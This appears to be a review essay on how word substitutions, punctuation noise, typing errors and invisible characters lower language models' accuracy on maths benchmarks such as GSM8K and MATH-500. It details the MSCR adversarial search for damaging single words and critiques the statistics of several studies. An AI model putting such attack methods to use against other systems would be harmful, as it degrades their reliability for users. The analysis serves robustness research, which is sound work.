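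The team checked every altered problem by hand and counted an attack as failed if it had changed the mathematics. In one successful attack, "a class of 50 students" became "a group of 50 students". ChatGPT had correctly answered the original problem, finding that 25 of the students like video games. In the altered version it did not subtract the 15 who bake or play basketball, and answered 40.

These are the results on 307 GSM8K problems of at most three steps, with no solved examples in the prompt:

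| Model | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Absolute drop | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large (0.8B) | 18.2% | 2.3% | 16.0 points | 88% |
| Flan-T5-xl (3B) | 21.2% | 3.6% | 17.6 points | 83% |
| ChatGLM2 (6B) | 54.4% | 23.8% | 30.6 points | 56% |
| ChatGPT (closed) | 84.7% | 49.5% | 35.2 points | 41% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that more accurate models are harder to attack. The attack success rates in these four results fit that conclusion, but the more accurate models also lost more percentage points of accuracy. The pattern weakens when the prompt includes four solved examples. With those examples, ChatGLM2 solved about twice as many of the original problems as Flan-T5-xl (65% against 32%), but the attack succeeded on 65% of the problems ChatGLM2 had solved, compared with 45% for Flan-T5-xl.

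The attack also succeeded more often on longer problems and on those with more numbers. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that complex problems are more vulnerable. But a longer problem also has more words to replace, so the search can try more changes.

### How MSCR finds its word

The three open-weight models in that experiment are long out of date. Sun, Dai and Ye (2026), in *MSCR*, attacked twelve newer ones, and their search changes only one word per problem. The acronym stands for multi-source candidate replacement. The preprint, *MSCR* (2025), describes three sources of replacement words:

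1. **The tested model's own vocabulary.** A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its embedding, and tokens with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings. For two embeddings *v* and *w*, the program calculates the cosine of the angle between them, *v*·*w* / (|*v*| |*w*|), which is 1 if they point the same way. It takes the ten nearest tokens and removes stray symbols and non-Latin text. Variants of the same word, such as "the" for "The", may stay.
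2. **WordNet**, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. The program keeps up to five synonyms.
3. **BERT**, an older language model trained to fill in blanks. The program blanks out the word and keeps every guess to which BERT gives a probability above 10%. There can be at most nine of these.

Each word can therefore have up to 24 candidates. The program inserts one, has the tested model solve the new version, and compares the result with the official answer. If they match, it restores the original word and tries the next candidate, moving on to the next word when the candidates run out. If they differ, the search stops, and a second model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, checks whether the answer is wrong for the altered problem. If it is, the problem counts as a failure for the tested model.

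Candidates from WordNet and BERT replace every occurrence of a word, so changing "one word" can alter the text in several places, while candidates from the model's own vocabulary usually replace only one occurrence.

| Model | GSM8K, before and after | Absolute drop | Relative drop | MATH-500, before and after | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.1 → 57.5% | 25.6 | 31% | 81.2 → 63.2% | 18.0 | 22% |
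| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 93.7 → 68.2% | 25.6 | 27% | 92.8 → 78.6% | 14.2 | 15% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.4 → 75.6% | 18.8 | 20% | 93.0 → 79.2% | 13.8 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 85.9 → 36.0% | 49.9 | 58% | 76.2 → 49.8% | 26.4 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.1 → 54.8% | 39.3 | 42% | 83.2 → 61.6% | 21.6 | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | 83.0 → 47.7% | 35.3 | 43% | 30.6 → 6.6% | 24.0 | 78% |
| Llama 3 70B | 93.9 → 65.4% | 28.4 | 30% | 57.6 → 45.0% | 12.6 | 22% |
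| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8 → 53.1% | 37.7 | 42% | 47.0 → 11.6% | 35.4 | 75% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.7 → 59.7% | 32.9 | 36% | 68.3 → 39.0% | 29.3 | 43% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.5 → 63.8% | 30.7 | 32% | 81.4 → 56.2% | 25.2 | 31% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 97.7 → 75.5% | 22.2 | 23% | 89.8 → 70.4% | 19.4 | 22% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.1 → 77.8% | 20.3 | 21% | 92.0 → 75.0% | 17.0 | 18% |

All the models are instruction-tuned versions, apart from the three R1-Distill models, which are DeepSeek's distillations of R1.

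### Size, family and training

Within a family, the larger models generally lost fewer points. Gemma 3 lost 30.7 points on GSM8K at 4B, 22.2 at 12B and 20.3 at 27B, so most of the improvement came between 4B and 12B. Llama 3 lost 35.3 points at 8B and 28.4 at 70B. The exception was the two smaller R1 distillations, which lost the same number of points, though this was a larger share of the 1.5B model's score.

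Size predicts robustness much less well across families than within them. Gemma 3 4B lost fewer points than Gemma 2 27B on both sets of problems, despite having about a seventh as many parameters. On GSM8K, the 1.5B distillation lost fewer points than Llama 3 70B, though about the same share of its score.

Clean accuracy does not explain the losses on GSM8K either. Five of the models solved between 93.7% and 94.5% of the original problems, so the absolute and relative drops rank them in the same order. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost the least (18.8 points), followed by the 7B distillation (25.6), Llama 3 70B (28.4), Gemma 3 4B (30.7) and Qwen2.5-Math-7B (39.3). The largest of these losses was about twice the smallest, whereas on GSM-Plus the Qwen and Llama models with equal clean accuracy had lost about equally.

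The most informative comparison is between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the 7B distillation. DeepSeek made the distillation by training the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on R1's long solutions, while Alibaba instruction-tuned the same base. The two models have almost the same clean accuracy, but the distillation lost 14 points fewer. The 1.5B models are related in the same way, and the gap between them is wider. The distillation lost 25.6 points and Alibaba's model lost 49.9. Training on long chains of thought therefore seems to help against this attack, unless it only makes a model's answers steadier from one attempt to the next.

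All twelve models lost fewer points on MATH-500 than on GSM8K, although MATH-500 problems are harder. Nine also lost a smaller share of their score. The exceptions are Llama 3 8B and the two Gemma 2 models, which had the lowest starting accuracy apart from Llama 3 70B. Llama 3 8B fell from 30.6% to 6.6%, a moderate loss in points but more than three-quarters of its original score.

The losses on MATH-500 may be smaller because many MATH problems are mostly formulas. "Find the greatest integer less than" followed by an expression has few words to replace, whereas a GSM8K story often has 40 or more. If so, the search had fewer attempts on MATH-500, and the two columns of losses do not show which kind of problem is more fragile.

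### Longer answers

The attack also made answers longer, and so more expensive to compute. On GSM8K, the average response from the Gemma 3 models roughly doubled in length, from 412 to 882 tokens for the 4B version. Responses from the R1 distillations became 1.5 to 1.8 times as long, and those from Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5-Math grew by 8% to 22%. For some problems, a reasoning model's response was more than ten times its original length.

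Sun and colleagues suggest that weaker models solve problems by applying a memorised template, so they do not reason further when the wording is unfamiliar. Their results fit this only partly, because the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrote just 8% more on GSM8K but 44% more on MATH-500.

The way the search selects answers may also contribute. It stops at the first wrong answer, and a model often writes a long response when its reasoning goes wrong. In one published example, "Below is the graph" became "under is the graph", and Gemma 3 27B then alternated between two values for 48 numbered steps before settling on the wrong one. The changed word may have caused the long response, or the search may have picked out one of the times the model rambles regardless of the wording.

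### Replacements that change the problem

Zhou and colleagues protected the important words and checked the results by hand, whereas the MSCR search protects no words. According to the preprint, the search's initial candidates include antonyms as well as synonyms. Words with opposite meanings tend to have similar embeddings because they occur in similar sentences. BERT may also produce a word that fits the sentence but changes the story, such as "bakes" in place of "burns" in the baker's problem.

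The second model is supposed to catch such cases, but it missed at least one of the published examples. In that example, Josh buys a house for 80,000 dollars and spends 50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. The official answer is a profit of 70,000 dollars. The search changed "by 150%" to "to 150%", and Gemma 3 27B answered 65,000.

That is a reasonable answer to the new question. If the house is now worth 150% of the $130,000 Josh spent in total, it is worth $195,000 and he has made $65,000. If the 150% refers only to the purchase price, he has lost $10,000. The old answer of $70,000 fits neither reading, yet *MSCR* lists the model's answer as an error.

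Other examples change almost nothing. "Carla" becomes "carla", "What is" becomes "What Is", and a stray underscore appears before "to". One replacement turns "less than" into "less Ethan", though a reader can still guess the intended meaning. The team describes the altered problems as highly consistent in meaning but reports no measurement of this, so it is unknown how much of the loss comes from problems whose meaning changed. That share probably differs between models, because some of the candidate replacements come from each model's own vocabulary.

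### Every candidate is another chance to fail

A more general difficulty is that the models' answers were partly random. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how it chooses among them. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, so it should give the same answer to the same prompt. At higher temperatures it sometimes takes a less probable one, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Zhou and colleagues used temperature 0, while Sun and colleagues used 0.6.

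Every candidate word therefore gives the model another chance to make a random mistake, even if the word itself is harmless. If a model solves an unchanged problem with probability *r* on each attempt, the chance of at least one error in *k* independent attempts is

1 − *r*^*k*

With *r* = 0.99 and *k* = 50, this is 1 − 0.605, so a model that is 99% reliable on a problem would still have about a 40% chance of getting it wrong at least once in a search through 50 harmless replacements.

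| Reliability per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 99% | 10% | 40% | 87% |
| 95% | 40% | 92% | almost 100% |

The preprint, including its appendices, does not report how many attempts the searches took. Fifty is a low guess. One of the preprint's GSM8K examples, about a man buying glasses, has 41 words. With only two usable candidates per word, a model would have to get about 80 versions right for the problem to count as solved.

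The preprint lacks a control that asks the unchanged question as often as the search asks altered ones. If a search has 80 candidates for a problem, the experimenter would ask the original question up to 80 times, at the same temperature, and stop at the first error. The resulting drop in accuracy would come from random mistakes alone, and only a drop beyond it can count as an effect of the changed words. The preprint's appendices give standard deviations, response lengths and further examples, but not this control.

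Several of the published errors look like ordinary slips. When "Josh" became "he" in one problem, Gemma 2 27B calculated 150% of 80,000 as 12,000. When "The" became "the" in another, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B correctly listed the eleven proper divisors of 220 but added them up to 220 instead of 284. The changed word could have caused these mistakes indirectly, since any change to the prompt can alter the text that follows. But the mistakes have no obvious connection to the changed word, and the models might have made them on the original wording too.

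Sun and colleagues ran each experiment three times, and the standard deviations were all below one point. This shows that the loss is repeatable, but not that the words caused it. A model that solves a problem nine times out of ten will almost always fail it at least once in 50 attempts, whichever words the search tries, so repeating the whole search would produce nearly the same loss each time.

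### What repetition alone does

Experiments on unchanged problems suggest roughly how large the control's loss might be. In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) had four open-weight models answer every GSM8K test question 50 times at temperature 0.7, close to the setting in MSCR. A model was nearly always right or nearly always wrong on most questions, but its accuracy fell in between on a minority.

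The standard errors that Zhang and colleagues report allow a simple estimate of how consistently each model answers the same question. If a model has probability *p* of solving a question, the chance that exactly one of two answers is correct is 2*p*(1 − *p*). The standard errors imply that this chance averages about 13% for Llama 3.1 8B, 12% for Ministral 8B, 7% for Qwen2.5 7B and 4% for Llama 3.1 70B. The three smaller models would therefore be more likely than the 70B model to fail during a long search, even if the changed words were harmless. This could explain part of the advantage of large models in the MSCR results.

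However, Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, collected 128 answers to each GSM8K question at temperature 1.0 and found no consistent link between a model's size and how much its scores varied.

The closest existing substitute for the control comes from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*. They collected 48 answers to each unchanged problem and estimated how often a model would get 16 attempts out of 16 right. If *c* of the 48 answers are right, the estimate is the number of ways to choose 16 answers from the right ones, divided by the number of ways to choose 16 from all 48:

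C(*c*, 16) / C(48, 16)

Some of their models also appear in MSCR. On the hardest of the five levels in MATH-500, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved 83.6% of the problems at temperature 0 but got all 16 attempts right on only 70.4%. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the figures were 65.7% and 57.6%. Requiring all 16 attempts to be right therefore lowered the two models' scores by 13 and 8 points, with no change to the wording of the problems.

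The MSCR losses on MATH-500, 13.8 and 21.6 points, cover all five levels. The hardest level makes up about a quarter of the set, so its 13 and 8 points amount to roughly 3.5 and 2 points overall. Random mistakes on easier problems would add to this, as would searches longer than 16 attempts. Chance probably accounts for a considerable part of the distilled model's loss, but these figures don't show how much.

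They do suggest that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is sensitive to wording. It lost less accuracy than the distilled 32B model under repetition, but more under the attack. If Liu and colleagues used similar sampling settings, unsteadiness alone probably doesn't explain why the maths-tuned model did worse. OpenAI's o3 also lost 16 points on GSM8K problems altered to defeat Gemma 3 27B, even though no search was run on o3 itself. This is another sign that the altered wording matters, although o3 would also lose points if the changes had altered the problems' meaning.

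Running the attack at temperature 0, as Zhou and colleagues did, removes the randomness between repeated attempts, but some right answers are still lucky. Song and colleagues describe a question about a boy who has paid 60 dollars for ten karate classes. His parents won't sign him up again if the classes he attends cost more than 10 dollars each, so he must attend six and can miss four. At temperature 0, Qwen2-7B worked out that each class costs 6 dollars, subtracted this from the ten classes and answered 4. This reasoning is wrong, and the model got the question wrong in 89% of the 128 random samples. Almost any change to the wording might turn a lucky answer like this into a wrong one, even at temperature 0.

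A follow-up test would help at either setting. Once the search has found a damaging word, the experimenter can ask the model the original and the altered problem 20 or more times each, at a temperature above 0, and compare the error rates. A word that misleads the model will raise the error rate. If the word just happened to be present when the model made a random mistake, the two rates will be about the same.

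## Punctuation and character noise across families and sizes

Random noise avoids the main difficulty with searched attacks because nobody keeps changing the prompt until the model fails. Three 2025 experiments compare open-weight models under such noise.

### Stray punctuation

The mildest kind of noise leaves every word intact. *ArithmAttack* (Ul Abedin, Qamar and colleagues, 2025) inserted six kinds of punctuation mark at random into the GSM8K test problems and 180 MultiArith problems. The number of marks inserted was 10%, 30% or 50% of the number of words. At 30%, the baker's problem might begin "A baker ; fills 6 trays ! with 12 , rolls each."

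Eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters answered the problems step by step, without solved examples. At the 10% level, they lost 0 to 5 points on GSM8K. The table gives the results at the 50% level.

| Model | GSM8K, before and after | Absolute drop | Relative drop | MultiArith, before and after | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.4 → 72.2% | 3.3 | 4% | 95.0 → 88.3% | 6.7 | 7% |
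| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.3 → 77.0% | 5.2 | 6% | 99.4 → 83.9% | 15.6 | 16% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 73.8 → 67.2% | 6.5 | 9% | 93.9 → 88.9% | 5.0 | 5% |
| Mathstral 7B | 77.6 → 70.7% | 7.0 | 9% | 96.1 → 87.2% | 8.9 | 9% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.1 → 36.4% | 5.7 | 14% | 73.9 → 65.6% | 8.3 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61.1 → 49.4% | 11.8 | 19% | 97.2 → 83.9% | 13.3 | 14% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.7 → 35.6% | 14.0 | 28% | 89.4 → 72.2% | 17.2 | 19% |
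| Zephyr 7B | 23.3 → 10.1% | 13.2 | 57% | 37.2 → 12.8% | 24.4 | 66% |

Ul Abedin and colleagues conclude that the Llama models are the most robust, and on GSM8K the three models with Llama weights lost the smallest shares of their scores. But these were also the largest models in the test, at 8B each, while the only Qwen model was 1.5B and the only Gemma model was 2B. The losses were also only loosely related to family. Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral 7B, lost more than half its score on both datasets.

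Whether maths tuning helped depends on the measure. Mathstral, the maths-tuned member of the Mistral family, had half Mistral 7B's attack success rate on GSM8K (20% against 40%, averaged over the three noise levels). At the 50% noise level, its accuracy fell by slightly more percentage points than Mistral 7B's, but by a smaller share of its original score. Scoring errors may also account for part of Mistral 7B's high attack success rate. When the team checked 100 of each model's GSM8K responses by hand, their scoring program had missed a correct answer in 9% of Mistral 7B's and none of Mathstral's. Maths tuning clearly improved accuracy on noisy problems, but these results are weak evidence that it made the model less sensitive to noise.

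Whether noise has a greater effect on GSM8K or MultiArith also depends on the measure. Ul Abedin and colleagues report a greater impact on GSM8K, the harder set, because attack success rates were higher there for every model except Zephyr. But in percentage points, seven of the eight models lost more accuracy on MultiArith at the 50% level.

Averaged over the three noise levels, Llama 3.1's attack success rate was 12.5% on GSM8K and 9.7% on MultiArith, but its relative drops in accuracy were 4% and 9.5%. On GSM8K, adding punctuation changed its answers from right to wrong on about 10% of all problems and from wrong to right on about 7%, so the gains offset most of the losses. Punctuation is unlikely to have made that many problems easier, so many of these changes probably reflect unstable answers.

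### Voting by several agents

If part of the loss comes from answers that vary between runs, asking the same model several times should help. *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six models. Each "agent" is a separate run of the same model with a different random seed. A program extracts the final answer from each run and picks the most common one.

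The team collected 25 answers to every question and grouped them to simulate votes with fewer answers. They reused the punctuation noise from ArithmAttack and added two kinds of typing error. For the first, a program replaced words with people's real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history. The second came from R²ATA, an existing set of problems with typing errors that an earlier search had selected to harm models' performance.

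These are the results on GSM8K with the Wikipedia misspellings, which did the most harm:

| Model | One answer, clean and misspelled | Absolute drop | Vote of 25, clean and misspelled | Absolute drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 81.9 → 57.3% | 24.6 | 93.0 → 72.2% | 20.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 87.5 → 75.0% | 12.5 | 93.4 → 83.7% | 9.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 84.9 → 58.2% | 26.7 | 90.9 → 67.4% | 23.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 91.1 → 74.0% | 17.1 | 94.2 → 80.2% | 14.0 |
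| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2 → 46.6% | 16.6 | 91.3 → 71.3% | 20.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.8 → 26.4% | 16.4 | 73.2 → 48.0% | 25.2 |

Voting raised every score. Averaged over all models and problem sets, the largest gains came from the first five agents. But the gap between scores on clean and misspelled problems shrank only a little for the Qwen and Gemma models, and widened for Llama and Mistral.

A simplified case shows why voting can have either effect. Suppose a model gives either the right answer, with probability *p*, or one particular wrong answer. A vote of 25 is right when at least 13 of the answers are:

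| *p* for one answer | Chance that a vote of 25 is right |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | almost 100% |
| 0.6 | 85% |
| 0.4 | 15% |

Voting removes random mistakes, but it makes an error more likely once that error has become the model's usual answer. If noise lowers *p* from 0.9 to 0.6, a single answer loses 30 percentage points of accuracy and the vote loses 15. If noise lowers *p* from 0.6 to 0.4, a single answer loses 20 points and the vote loses 69.

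Alavi and colleagues offer a similar explanation. All 25 answers come from one model reading the same garbled text, so the noise tends to push them towards the same mistake. In one of their examples, the problem about Janet's ducks, "She eats three" became "The eats three" and the four eggs for baking became "Width four". The model ignored those four eggs and answered 26 dollars instead of 18. A person might well do the same, and voting cannot recover a fact that is no longer clear in the text. Some of the remaining gap may therefore come from problems whose wording was damaged.

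Within both the Qwen and Gemma families, the larger model lost fewer points, and voting did not make up for the difference in size. A vote over 25 answers from Qwen3 4B beat a single answer from Qwen3 14B on clean problems, by 93.0% to 87.5%, but lost to it on misspelled ones, by 72.2% to 75.0%.

Llama's single-answer scores need more caution. It solved 63% of the clean GSM8K problems here, compared with 82% in ArithmAttack, and on MultiArith it did better with the R²ATA errors than without them (81% against 75%). Alavi and colleagues acknowledge that their program may have misread some answers, which could explain part of this. Voting over 25 answers brought Llama to 100% on clean MultiArith problems, so maths caused few of its failures there.

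### Typing errors, shuffled letters and invisible characters

Misspellings both remove correct letters and add wrong ones, so an experiment that treats them as one kind of noise can't show which change does the harm. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, separated three kinds of damage to GSM8K problems:

- **Typing errors.** Each chosen word gets four edits. A program deletes a letter, replaces another with one that looks similar or is near it on the keyboard, swaps two neighbours and inserts a random letter. "World" might become "w0adl".
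- **Shuffled letters.** The program puts all the letters of each chosen word in random order, so "world" might become "rodlw".
- **Invisible characters.** The program inserts one, two or three special Unicode characters after every visible character, including spaces. The text looks unchanged on a screen.

For the first two kinds, the program chose 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the words with at least three letters. The 30% typing-error setting is harsher than it sounds, because few people make four mistakes in one word. All the models ran at temperature 0. The next table gives their accuracy with thinking switched off.

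| Model | Clean | 30% typing errors | 30% shuffled | 100% shuffled | One invisible character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.0% | 17.2% | 26.5% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 77.4% | 30.1% | 44.8% | 3.1% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.9% | 33.1% | 57.5% | 7.1% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 45.9% | 67.0% | 14.0% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.7% | 54.0% | 75.8% | 26.7% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 62.0% | 83.0% | 62.2% | 53.6% |
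| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 94.1% | 48.2% | 71.6% | 40.7% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 94.8% | 50.3% | 85.7% | 71.6% | 66.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 62.5% | 79.8% | 35.8% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.3% | 69.0% | 87.5% | 82.6% | 82.2% |

Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, fell from 94% to 48% with typing errors but only to 72% with shuffled letters. Both kinds of noise affected the same share of words, and every other model in the table also did worse with typing errors. Zhuo and colleagues point out that a shuffled word keeps all its letters, while typing errors destroy some. When they applied the four edits separately, deleting a letter did the most damage and inserting one did the least. Typing errors also break words into unusual tokens, but this seems to be a small part of the problem, since splitting undamaged words into single letters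 lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's score by less than 3 points.

Switching thinking on helped in most of these conditions:

| Model, thinking off and on | 30% typing errors | 30% shuffled | 100% shuffled | One invisible character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48.2 → 61.6% | 71.6 → 81.5% | 40.7 → 38.4% | 43.4 → 57.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 50.3 → 68.4% | 85.7 → 91.8% | 71.6 → 58.0% | 66.3 → 79.8% |
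| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 69.0 → 74.8% | 87.5 → 91.9% | 82.6 → 90.4% | 82.2 → 88.5% |

The exception is text with every eligible word shuffled, where thinking lowered the scores of both Qwen models but raised DeepSeek's. Even with thinking on, the typing errors lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's score by 34 points from a clean score of 95.6%.

Extra writing could help by letting the model restore the text before solving the problem. Qwen3-30B-A3B often did this even with thinking off. Zhuo and colleagues tested whether it mattered by telling the model either to rewrite the problem or not to. At the 30% shuffle setting, accuracy was 76% with rewriting and 69% without. With typing errors, the two scores were almost the same, at 49% and 48%, perhaps because the model could no longer identify some of the original words.

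Rewriting the problem in clean text mattered most when the noise was invisible characters. Llama 3.1 70B solved 10% of these problems, and in 95% of its responses it did not try to write out a clean version. When the prompt included one solved example that began by restoring the text, Llama's accuracy rose to 51%. The same example raised Qwen3-30B-A3B from 43% to 79%. Llama's very low score therefore partly reflects its default behaviour, and developers can avoid the problem by deleting invisible characters before the model receives the text.

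Zhuo and colleagues describe Qwen and DeepSeek as more robust than Llama. That holds for invisible characters, but with typing errors Llama 3.1 70B beat every Qwen3 model that had thinking switched off. The comparison between families is also less reliable because the general instruction before each problem was in Chinese for Qwen and DeepSeek and in English for Llama.

### Size and the type of noise

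Qwen3-8B, 14B and 32B provide the clearest evidence that size helps. They scored 46%, 54% and 62% with typing errors, and differences in basic ability at these problems can hardly explain the gaps, because their clean scores are within 3 points of each other. The Qwen and Gemma pairs in the voting experiment also suggest that size helps. ArithmAttack adds little evidence because it doesn't compare different sizes within one generation of a model family. Its two smallest models lost a lot of accuracy, but so did Zephyr at 7B.

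Zhuo and colleagues write that larger Qwen3 models are consistently more robust, but some of their scores contradict this. Qwen3-235B-A22B did worse than the 32B model with typing errors, and the 14B model did worse than the 4B and 8B models with invisible characters. The first exception may arise because the 235B model uses only about 22 billion parameters for each token, but the same model did better than the 32B model with shuffled letters and invisible characters.

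The type of noise often matters more than the choice of model. In the voting experiment, the heaviest punctuation lowered single-answer accuracy on GSM8K by 1 to 9 points, with Mistral 7B losing the most. The Wikipedia misspellings lowered it by at least 12.5 points for every model, with Qwen3 14B losing the least. On MultiArith, punctuation did more harm than misspellings. With 25 votes, all six models solved every misspelled problem, but Llama 3.1 solved only 93% of the problems with heavy punctuation. The dictionary of misspellings may have changed fewer words in those short problems.

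These conditions differ in the amount of noise as well as its type. The Wikipedia misspellings could alter most of the words in a problem, whereas the R²ATA errors lowered single-answer accuracy on GSM8K by at most 6 points, even though a search had chosen them to do damage. Even typing errors of similar frequency can differ widely in their effect. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with simulated keyboard slips and to 56.9% with swapped letters.

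## The same typing errors on four datasets, and why maths may lose more

The experiments so far tested models on maths alone, so they can't show whether typing errors hurt maths more than other tasks. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* compares the same errors on four sets of questions:

- BoolQ asks a yes-or-no question about a passage.
- PIQA asks which of two methods would achieve an everyday goal.
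- HellaSwag asks which of four endings best continues a text.
- GSM8K is the usual set of grade-school maths problems.

The team tested four instruction-tuned open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, at temperature 0. For keyboard errors, a program replaced one character in each chosen word with its neighbour on the keyboard, turning "explains" into "expkains". For swapped letters, it exchanged two adjacent characters, turning "melted" into "meltde". The team also tested added filler such as "um" and "you know". The table gives percentage accuracy for clean text, keyboard errors and swapped letters, in that order. The errors affected 10% of the words, and each score is an average over three samples of 1,000 questions.

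| Model | BoolQ | PIQA | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.5 / 80.9 / 82.6 | 84.3 / 67.3 / 64.5 | 69.3 / 50.7 / 46.9 | 80.4 / 72.9 / 58.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.4 / 72.3 / 75.2 | 75.8 / 58.6 / 63.0 | 49.3 / 37.3 / 35.4 | 69.8 / 51.8 / 42.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 84.7 / 73.1 / 75.8 | 69.3 / 54.9 / 54.1 | 41.3 / 34.7 / 33.6 | 39.7 / 27.6 / 20.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 87.8 / 80.3 / 81.2 | 89.2 / 72.5 / 72.1 | 86.3 / 69.3 / 70.8 | 84.5 / 70.6 / 56.9 |

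Filler never cost a model more than 2 points.

The team concludes that multi-step reasoning is the most vulnerable. The results for swapped letters support this, with accuracy falling by an average of 24 points on GSM8K, 16 on PIQA, 15 on HellaSwag and 7 on BoolQ. But keyboard errors lowered accuracy more on PIQA (16 points) and HellaSwag (14) than on GSM8K (13), and least on BoolQ (9). Llama was the only model whose accuracy fell most on GSM8K when the prompts had keyboard errors.

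The ranking of the models on GSM8K also depends on the measure:

| Model | Keyboard errors, absolute drop | Relative drop | Swapped letters, absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.5 | 9% | 21.8 | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.0 | 26% | 27.8 | 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.1 | 30% | 19.6 | 49% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 13.9 | 16% | 27.6 | 33% |

With swapped letters, Mistral lost the fewest points but the largest share of its score. It would be a poor choice for misspelled maths problems, since it solved only 20% of them. Gemma solved the most problems with either kind of error, although Qwen was better on clean text. With keyboard errors, Gemma led Qwen by only 2 points when 10% of the words had errors, but by 16 points when 30% did.

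### Lucky guesses

Guessing would get about half the answers right on BoolQ and PIQA, a quarter on HellaSwag and almost none on GSM8K. GSM8K scores can therefore fall further, which could make performance on maths look more fragile than it is.

The chance-corrected drop accounts for this by dividing the points lost by how far the clean score was above guessing. Keyboard errors lowered Llama's score by 18.0 points on GSM8K and 11.1 on BoolQ. Its clean score was 69.8 points above guessing on GSM8K but only 33.4 on BoolQ, so the chance-corrected drops are 26% and 33%, and BoolQ now has the larger drop. The table gives the chance-corrected drops for keyboard errors and then for swapped letters.

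| Model | BoolQ | PIQA | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 18% / 13% | 50% / 58% | 42% / 51% | 9% / 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% / 25% | 67% / 50% | 49% / 57% | 26% / 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 33% / 26% | 75% / 79% | 40% / 47% | 30% / 49% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 20% / 17% | 43% / 44% | 28% / 25% | 16% / 33% |

By this measure, keyboard errors did the least damage on GSM8K for all four models. Swapped letters did more damage on GSM8K than on BoolQ, but less than on PIQA.

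The correction is only as accurate as its estimate of the score from guessing. About 62% of the answers in BoolQ's validation set are "yes", so a model could score about 62% by always answering yes. With 62% as the baseline, Llama's loss on BoolQ from keyboard errors rises from 33% to 52%.

Unreadable answers have the opposite effect. If the scoring program marks replies with no clear choice as wrong, a model can score below 50% on two-choice questions. This probably happened. With keyboard errors in 30% of the words, Mistral scored 45% on PIQA, lower than random guessing would usually score on 1,000 questions. In another experiment by the team, Llama rewrote damaged BoolQ questions before answering them, and its accuracy fell from 73% to 13%. The team blames changes to the passages, but a model that had only lost the relevant facts would still guess right about half the time. The paper explains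 how the team extracted answers for GSM8K but not for the other datasets, so the number of unreadable replies on those is unknown. If there were many, the chance-corrected drops there are too large.

The results with 30% of the words damaged show why the baseline matters. With keyboard errors, the models scored between 45% and 51% on PIQA, no better than guessing. On GSM8K, Gemma still solved 35% of the problems, nearly half as many as before. It lost more percentage points on GSM8K than on PIQA (45 against 34), but kept more of its ability on GSM8K.

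### Other comparisons between maths and language tasks

The same reversal appears in a larger experiment. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models with MulTypo, a program that imitates typing errors on the keyboards of 12 languages. For example, it replaces a letter with a neighbour on the same row, and it swaps two letters only if a typist would use different hands for them. People judged about 10 of 15 English sentences with these errors natural, compared with about 5 of 15 with cruder random errors.

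Zhao and colleagues found that maths suffered more than deciding whether one sentence follows from another. But the second task has only three possible answers. These are the scores of Gemma 3 4B, averaged over English, German, French and Hindi, when the number of errors rises from 10% to 70% of the number of words:

| Task | Possible answers | 10% errors | 70% errors | Absolute drop | Chance-corrected drop |
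|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 3 | 55.8% | 43.2% | 12.6 | 56% |
| Belebele (reading comprehension) | 4 | 76.6% | 61.9% | 14.7 | 29% |
| MMMLU (exam questions) | 4 | 43.4% | 31.3% | 12.2 | 66% |
| MGSM (grade-school maths) | Any number | 53.8% | 38.8% | 15.0 | 28% |

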